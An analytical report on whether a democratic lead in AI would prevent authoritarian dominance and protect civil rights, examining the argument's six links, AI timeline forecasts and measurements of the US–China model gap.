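# Would rapid progress towards superintelligence shift power between free and authoritarian states, and would a democratic lead protect civil rights?

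## The claim and the links it depends on

Since 2024, essayists, AI companies and American officials have made versions of the argument that democracies must lead in artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that within a few years AI systems may become so capable that the state with the best ones can dominate the others. If that state is authoritarian, political freedom may not survive inside its borders or beyond them. Democratic states, in practice the United States and its allies, therefore have to stay ahead of China, they say. They use this argument to defend limits on chip sales to China and, often, to oppose slowing AI development at home. Some critics say they are wrong about which side has the advantage, and others say AI development should not be described as a race.

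### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and science about as much as the industrial revolution did. This defines the AI by its effects, without specifying what the system would be like. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, uses a more concrete term, "powerful AI", in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, does tasks that take days or weeks on its own, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The system would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment by computer.

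Superintelligence, a stronger notion than transformative AI, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It remains hypothetical, as Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Researchers disagree about whether present methods will lead to it. An argument that depends on superintelligence is therefore harder to defend than one that needs only transformative AI.

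A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute is central to the argument because of the scaling laws, which describe how models have been observed to improve predictably as developers add compute and data. Chips are also physical objects supplied by a handful of firms, so a government can hope to count them and keep them from a rival, which is much harder to do with ideas.

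Free states have competitive elections and enforceable civil liberties, and authoritarian states do not. The usual ratings come from two indices. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores political rights and civil liberties and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, distinguishes liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. Both reassess countries every year, and ratings sometimes change. A state can be free when it takes the lead in AI and less free some years later. In this report, "civil rights" means legally enforceable protections against the state and equal treatment by it, including privacy, speech, due process and the vote.

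### Who makes the claim

The claim builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage, which he described in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a superiority in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He argued that whether any one project would gain this advantage depends mainly on how far ahead the front-runner is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the front-runner is six months ahead and the transition takes six weeks, it will finish before its nearest rival starts. If the transition takes ten years, the two will go through most of it at the same time. Bostrom's argument covered any project, public or private, and he did not argue that democracies had to win. Later writers applied it to a race between a democratic bloc and an authoritarian one.

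Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund, made the claim most bluntly in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. His distinctive premise is how fast progress will be. He extrapolates from trends in compute and algorithms to automated AI research, and from there to a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years would then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough if the acceleration were very rapid. He thinks such an advantage would probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent. He also fears that a dictatorship could become permanent, because a dictator with obedient robotic soldiers and police would no longer need to worry about coups or revolts. His case for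 democracy is more modest than the chapter's title suggests. He writes that he does not claim to know the right values, so he prefers a system that can correct its errors.

Amodei has made this case repeatedly, and it has changed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by default, and concluded that a coalition of democracies would have to secure the advantage. The sequel of January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, is much darker and rests the case on two premises. The first is that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas AI systems might not. The second is that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead and become hard to catch. The sequel also ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among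 the actors Amodei worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies with large datacentres.

By June 2026 the language about power was even stronger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to be the dominant source of a nation's military and economic strength. He imagines 100 million artificial geniuses, with ten million assigned to strategy, ten million to drone manufacture, ten million to weapons research and so on, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while keeping the American lead.

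Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts more weight on who sets the rules for AI than on conquest. Its distinctive premise is that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the norms for its use everywhere. The company describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and another in which Chinese models are only a few months behind, and says that tighter export controls and action against the copying of American models would determine which one happens. Anthropic sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrain, so the recommendation suits its business. The paper concedes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

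Buchanan and Collins (2026), both former White House officials under President Biden, hold in *The Bitter Struggle*, a book dated November 2026, that inventing AI is only part of the contest, that democracies are so far failing to deploy it, and that the deepest conflict will take place inside democracies, between security and liberty. In his GZERO Media interview, *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan also argues for building a lead over China and then using it to put safety first. Aschenbrenner similarly suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months checking its systems.

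Trump administration officials speak more of winning. As 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts, the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. In September 2026 the president himself posted about who wins, and Leavy (2026) applauded him for it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The official version is also distinctly commercial, since the plan promotes the export of American chips and models on the view that the country whose technology others use has the upper hand. Amodei accepts exports to allies but not to China. He says that counting chip sales there as a victory is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting about who made the casings.

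The claim that democracies "must lead" therefore has several versions, which need different evidence. The lead said to matter ranges from a few months to three years, and its supposed benefits range from influence over technical standards to military supremacy. Evidence that a lead would bring influence over standards is not evidence that it would bring military supremacy.

### Two ways of rejecting it

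The opposite claim is that open societies are at a disadvantage. Gardels (2026) makes this case in *Why China Will Rule AI*, a September 2026 essay in Noema, the magazine he edits. He argues that no Western institution has the authority to impose control on frontier AI. In his account, scientists warn of the dangers, legislators are slow to act, the public distrusts the companies' motives, and the best remaining hope is that the companies slow down voluntarily. China's Communist Party, he says, has the authority to impose control and intends to use it. His main evidence is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists the dangers of AI to political security, cybersecurity and secrecy.

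A list of dangers shows that the Party is aware of them, but it doesn't show that the Party can control the systems. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories often release models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but its findings fit badly with the idea that the Party has firm control. Unlike Gardels, Buchanan warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control AI. Gardels's title also doesn't match his argument, because the power to restrain AI developers is different from the ability to build the best models. A government that uses that power freely may fall behind as a result.

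Other critics reject the race itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark criticizes the strategy Amodei has called an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies outruns China. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for AI that matches people at most mental work.) Tegmark considers the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics, because nobody yet knows how to control the machines the winner would own. If he is right, which country builds such machines first matters much less than whether anyone builds them before people know how to control them.

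A more political objection is that technology executives and officials use the Chinese threat to justify an unpopular building programme. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* makes this argument, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed a datacentre in their area. Executives and officials do have a motive to exaggerate the threat, which is a reason to check the claim but does not show that it is false.

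Bauschard (2026), the most useful of the critics, concedes in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He then asks four questions, and the argument can fail on any of them: what a lead consists of, how large it must be, how long it must last, and how a better model turns into military domination.

### Six links

Taken apart in this way, the full claim needs six things to be true.

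1. Transformative AI arrives within years. If it takes several decades, the present distribution of chips and talent tells us little about who will have it.
2. One side has a measurable lead, meaning that the follower needs some number of months to reach the leader's present capability. The sides could also be level, or each ahead in something different.
3. The lead lasts long enough to be of use. Theft, smuggled chips or plain imitation could end it. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories greatly improved their security.
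4. The lead turns into military and economic power. Bauschard complains that advocates let manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances fade into the background here.
5. AI makes repression under autocracy stronger or more durable than it would otherwise be. There is an awkward possibility at this point, which Amodei raises himself: several powers might each have strong AI, none able to overpower the rest, and each might still crush dissent at home. An autocrat who can do that from second place is not stopped by a democratic lead.
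6. The leading democracy protects rights, its own citizens' and, in the more ambitious versions, other people's.

Someone might find every one of these quite likely and still be too confident in the whole. Give each link a probability of 80% and suppose that they are independent, so that the truth of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all six hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

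or 26%. At 90% each it is 53%, and at 70% each it is 12%. These are illustrations and not estimates, and the number of links is partly a matter of taste: a critic who cut the same story into twelve steps at 80% would get 7%.

The larger problem is that the links are not independent. The probabilities to multiply are those of each link given that the earlier ones hold, and these can differ greatly from the unconditional ones. Much depends on whether AI comes to do most AI research. Suppose there is an even chance that it does, and that each link has a 95% chance of holding if it does and a 65% chance if progress is more gradual. The average for each link is still 80%, but the chance that all six hold is the average of 0.95⁶ (74%) and 0.65⁶ (8%), or about 41%, compared with 26% if the links were independent.

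Dependence between the links can also make the claim less likely. The systems that would let a democracy overpower its rivals would need few operators, and Amodei fears that this would let a democratic government evade the safeguards that restrain its army and intelligence services. Bauschard goes further and asks why, if AI becomes strong enough to overcome every other source of power, the United States should expect to control it. On either view, the sixth link is less likely to hold if the fourth does. If the first five links hold at 80% each but the sixth then drops to 50%, the chance that all six hold is 16%. If we know nothing about how the links depend on each other, six links at 80% are compatible with a combined chance anywhere from zero to 80%.

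A low total would not mean the danger can be ignored, because the danger depends on fewer links than the remedy. For an authoritarian state to dominate and entrench itself, it must be in the lead and only the first five links must hold. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 33%, and if the chance that China is the leader is one in five, the result is about 7%. People insure their houses against fires far less likely than that, even though a house can be rebuilt. A political order that no one could ever overthrow would be a permanent loss, so even a chance of a few per cent could justify expensive precautions.

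The same reasoning applies to the dangers of racing. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an all-out effort to stay ahead cuts the chance of authoritarian domination from 7% to 3% but raises the chance that humans lose control of AI from 5% to 10%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the effort has made things worse.

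## Testing the forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

The arrival date of transformative AI matters to the claim mainly because the American advantage in chips is temporary. China is building its own chip industry, and once its factories make good chips in quantity, no foreign government can restrict its supply. Today's distribution of chips may determine who leads if the decisive years in AI come before then. If they come later, export controls will have slowed China too early to affect the outcome, and the case for a lasting American lead has to rest on something other than the current chip advantage.

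Nobody knows when China will catch up in chips. If, for illustration, it does so in 2032, the relevant part of a forecast is the probability that transformative AI arrives before then, which can't be worked out from the median alone. Two forecasters could both give 2035 as their median and still disagree about whether chips matter, if one is nearly certain of the mid-2030s and the other thinks transformative AI will come either in the next few years or not for decades.

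### Adding up orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's forecast in Situational Awareness adds up three kinds of progress, measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Developers use more compute, find algorithms that get the same result from less compute, and "unhobble" their models. Unhobbling is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, for instance by reasoning step by step or operating software. Multiplying the gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute", so ten times the compute with algorithms ten times as efficient is equivalent to a hundred times the compute.

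Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released about four years apart. Training compute grew from roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, a factor of 2,000 to 10,000, or 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms added one or two more. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another three to six orders of magnitude over the following four years, including gains from unhobbling, and therefore a jump in ability of about the same size. By about 2027, that jump would take AI from the level of the high-school student to that of an expert who can do any job that people do remotely.

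Outsiders can check the compute term fairly well. The algorithmic term is harder to check because the best long series of data came from image recognition, where efficiency improved by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021, and the data on language models were thinner. Unhobbling has no natural unit, so he can add it to the others only by feel. The scale of school ages is weaker still, because nothing guarantees that the distance from student to expert equals the distance from preschooler to student. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same criticism of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), since a higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how many times better.

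Aschenbrenner also argues that growth cannot continue at this rate. By the end of the decade, the largest training clusters would cost around a trillion dollars, and spending could then grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers will also have used up the one-off gains from specialising their chips for AI. He therefore spreads his probability evenly over orders of magnitude instead of years, which concentrates it in the late 2020s. If AI has not crossed the threshold by about 2030, the chance in each later year is much lower. On his view, transformative AI probably arrives while the American chip advantage is intact, but if it doesn't, China may have a long time to catch up.

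### Extrapolating task horizons

Most forecasters now start from a trend supplied by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. They timed human experts on a collection of software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time the work would take a person. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in minutes, or fail at it.

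METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, and the 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. The 50% horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours. That would take about 14 months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, or about 24 months at the average pace since 2019 of one every seven months.

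*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and the working week is a round number, but they are enough to repeat the earlier calculation, counting from Astra's release in September.

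| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, March 2026 | 5.75 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| About 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |

At the faster pace, the new measurement barely changes the forecast date. A model on the four-month trend would have reached about 45 hours by September, and METR measured about 40. (METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in between, so the two measurements are not strictly comparable.) The date depends more on the doubling time, and on the choice between 50% and 80% success, than on the new data. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth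 would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a sizable part of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace as in the November update. The slowdown had not come by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

These numbers are less exact than they look in the table. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them.

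Better measurement is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With month-long tasks, the attempts would take 16,700 hours and cost over five million dollars at the same wages. AI models would have improved by the time people finished the tasks.

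The shape of the trend is also open to doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Because part of the growth in earlier years required less improvement in ability, a trend line fitted through those years may be too steep. Outside that range the relation is close to linear, so his result gives no particular reason to expect progress to stall at 40 hours.

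### From test tasks to real work

It doesn't follow from METR's graph that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting it to suggest this. A one-month horizon would mean that a model completes half of some well-specified, month-long computer tasks. Transformative AI has to change the economy and science, which involve laboratories, factories, customers, and a great deal of work that has no written grading criteria.

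Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. METR's November update included some of that other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

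The best evidence about long tasks in ordinary use comes from the AI companies, which have a stake in the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates suggest that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours. In METR's tests, this 50% horizon is about 40 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the comparison at 80% success and finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

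How much this matters depends on whether the gap is stable. Some of it was predictable, because METR times competent people who are new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. On my rough reading of OpenAI's figures, this alone could explain most of the gap at 50% success, but much less of it at 80%. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, which would delay the dates in the table by about 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one, without refuting the forecasts. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Yet the success rate of OpenAI's models on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled, from 23% in March to 46% in October. Models seem to be getting much better at succeeding sometimes, but only a little better at succeeding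 reliably.

The sceptics' best argument is about dependability. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. If a model scores 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours, the same curve reaches 99% at about four minutes. That figure is rough, because it extends the curve into the range where Fithian found it nearly flat. Even so, a bank or a hospital that wants 99% reliability would be limited to tasks measured in minutes, while headlines report task lengths in days. Some kinds of work can tolerate more failure. A system that solved one in a hundred important scientific problems, and could tell which one it had solved, would be transformative.

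Cost is a lesser obstacle, for now. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. A company will pay that much to speed up a scarce researcher, but not to replace a bookkeeper. But the computing costs OpenAI less than list prices suggest, and the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects more fundamentally that language models do not acquire an adequate model of the physical world, and that making them bigger will not give them one. Aschenbrenner replies that critics such as LeCun have repeatedly predicted a plateau that never came. He adds that AI can master AI research, which people do at computers, without first mastering the physical world, and that the improved systems can then work on robotics. I think this is a good reply, but it makes the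 whole forecast depend on automated research. That research requires choosing what to investigate, which is the sort of judgment on which the models METR tested did badly.

### The model behind "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds that dependence into its model. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding and then, during 2027, develops into superintelligence. Its later model uses a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is one it would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and of the three it is the closest to the capability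 the geopolitical claim depends on.

The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires and when developers will have it, with each gain in automation speeding up the next. For a long time, the requirement was derived from METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved in April from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Eli Lifland had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, his impression of Opus 4.6 moved the forecast about six months earlier.

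In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) themselves acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer a newer method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how fast the amount of uplift above one doubles, then extrapolate. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5, and after three doublings it is 4, for an uplift of 5. This method avoids having to choose a horizon, but it needs accurate figures for uplift, and engineers are poor judges of their own speed.

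In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Five days after METR's report, the group announced that all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's earliest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

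The forecasters used several methods, most of which give a date in 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and staff reports of uplift point to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, has a median of February 2027. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use Anthropic's data and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other single source.

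The February date is also doubtful because, before the report, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. A result this unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong, and keeping only the few runs that match the result does not fix the model. In the typical run that was kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, which is hard to reconcile with METR's failure to get a single useful test design from the AI models. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry, may have made errors, and have no firm explanation of where the model went wrong.

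### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys don't depend on a single model, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The group also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Many respondents seem to have had no settled view and to have been reacting to the wording.

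A straight line between the 10% and 50% points gives about a 20% chance by 2032, my illustrative date for Chinese chips. I would not rely heavily on these answers, because they are three years old and predate most of the progress described above. They still fairly represent what the field at large thought when it was not looking at METR's graph.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, publishes two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, requires one system to pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder question requires, among other things, a long conversation with suspicious experts and the assembly of a complicated model car from its instructions. Neither question includes an economic criterion. A system could satisfy the easier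 question without affecting the balance of power. The harder question could also remain unmet after a system had completely changed that balance, if that system could not assemble the car.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about whole scenarios instead. In late 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by the end of 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. This scenario is much closer to transformative AI than a list of tests is, and its five-year horizon is useful for the chip question. The AI Futures Project thought the chance was far higher at the time.

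### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In August 2021, professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but it scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

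People who follow AI professionally have also underestimated its progress recently. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, and the November measurement is right at her 80th percentile. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up at Anthropic surprised METR's own team. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

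AI 2027 erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They later raised the figure to about 75%. They calculated that at 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By my arithmetic, 75% gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. They were grading their own forecast, which is reason for some suspicion, but the 65% result doesn't flatter them. Most people thought the scenario absurd in 2025, and it has turned out to be months late rather than decades.

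Median forecasts have moved much earlier within a few years. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task fell from 2060 to 2047, and for every occupation from 2164 to 2116. The median for Metaculus's harder question fell from around the middle of the century to the early 2030s between 2021 and 2023. Good forecasters should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, but nearly all of these revisions have been earlier. This suggests that the older medians were too late, and perhaps that the current ones still are.

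I would not infer too much about when transformative AI will arrive from forecasters' record so far, because that record comes mostly from benchmarks, which favour the kinds of work where AI improves fastest. A forecaster can greatly underestimate AI's progress on olympiad problems and still be about right about its effect on the economy.

### Forecasts after November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic shifted the views of several prominent people at once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. Cotra says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Christiano and Cotra are married and share many premises,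 so their views should not count as independent evidence. Even among people who worry about these risks, the prevailing view is still that the gravest ones are a few years away.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it would help competitors. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complains that too much is missing, and Cotra herself asks for more and better concrete evidence. The blogger thezvi has long expected rapid progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

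For the chip question, the old survey of researchers implies a probability of about 20% by 2032. The AI Futures Project's numbers imply well over 50%, since its members already give 35% to 65% before 2028. If we take that second estimate to be 80% and weight the two equally, the average is 50%. My own guess is somewhat higher, because surveys have often predicted advances later than they happened, but I can't defend the 80% per link used as an illustration earlier.

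Months or many years could pass between a company building a Superhuman AI Researcher and that system changing any army or economy. The forecasts for 2027 also assume that nobody slows down on purpose, but Amodei and others are now asking companies to slow down. Each year of delay would use up a year of the chip advantage. Rushing would also put the lead at risk. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

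## Measuring how far the United States is ahead of China

The American lead is the time China would take to reach present American capability. Nobody can measure that directly because it lies in the future, so evaluators measure a lag instead. They test a Chinese model, find the American model that does about equally well, and count the months between the two releases. The lag equals the lead only if Chinese developers take as long to get from that level to present American capability as American developers did.

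### Models

Epoch AI has tracked the gap since 2023 with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Every model to hold the top score in that time has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's other well-known figure, four months, measures how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resampled data sets that Epoch used to estimate uncertainty. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six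 months.

Epoch AI also measures the gap in index points, where it averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points equal about seven months of progress, and the interval runs from six months to a little over nine. A four-month lag would correspond to fewer than 5 points. The lenient test explains much of the mismatch between the lag in months and the gap in points, and the figure in points is safer to use.

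Companies release models at intervals, and two models rarely have the same score, so the measured lead also depends on the counting method. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three methods: count from the nearest frontier model above the Chinese one, count from the nearest one below, or compare smooth trend lines. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). The lag is therefore five months by the first method and more than eight by the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi and scored 159.4, a gap of 7.8 points, or 6.6 months at the trend rate.

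The lag also grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release. If a Chinese model is six months behind at release and its successor arrives three months later, the lag reaches nine months just before the successor comes out. Evaluations of new Chinese models therefore measure the lag when it is shortest. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, shortly after its release, and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

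The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a larger gap than Epoch's four months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind. It used a statistical model from school testing, in which each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's ability scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). How much this raises the success rate depends on the task's difficulty. On a hard task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that DeepSeek solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8% of the time, a gap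 of less than 3 points.

Headlines that give the gap as a percentage are therefore of little use. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the American lead had shrunk to 3% by early October, from about 15% earlier in the year. The scores were 83.4 and 81.1 on LiveBench, a public set of puzzles and tasks. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in the spring. Yet at the end of November the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, a gap of 28%. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the weeks before. Converting any of these percentages into months requires knowing how fast the top score on that test rises.

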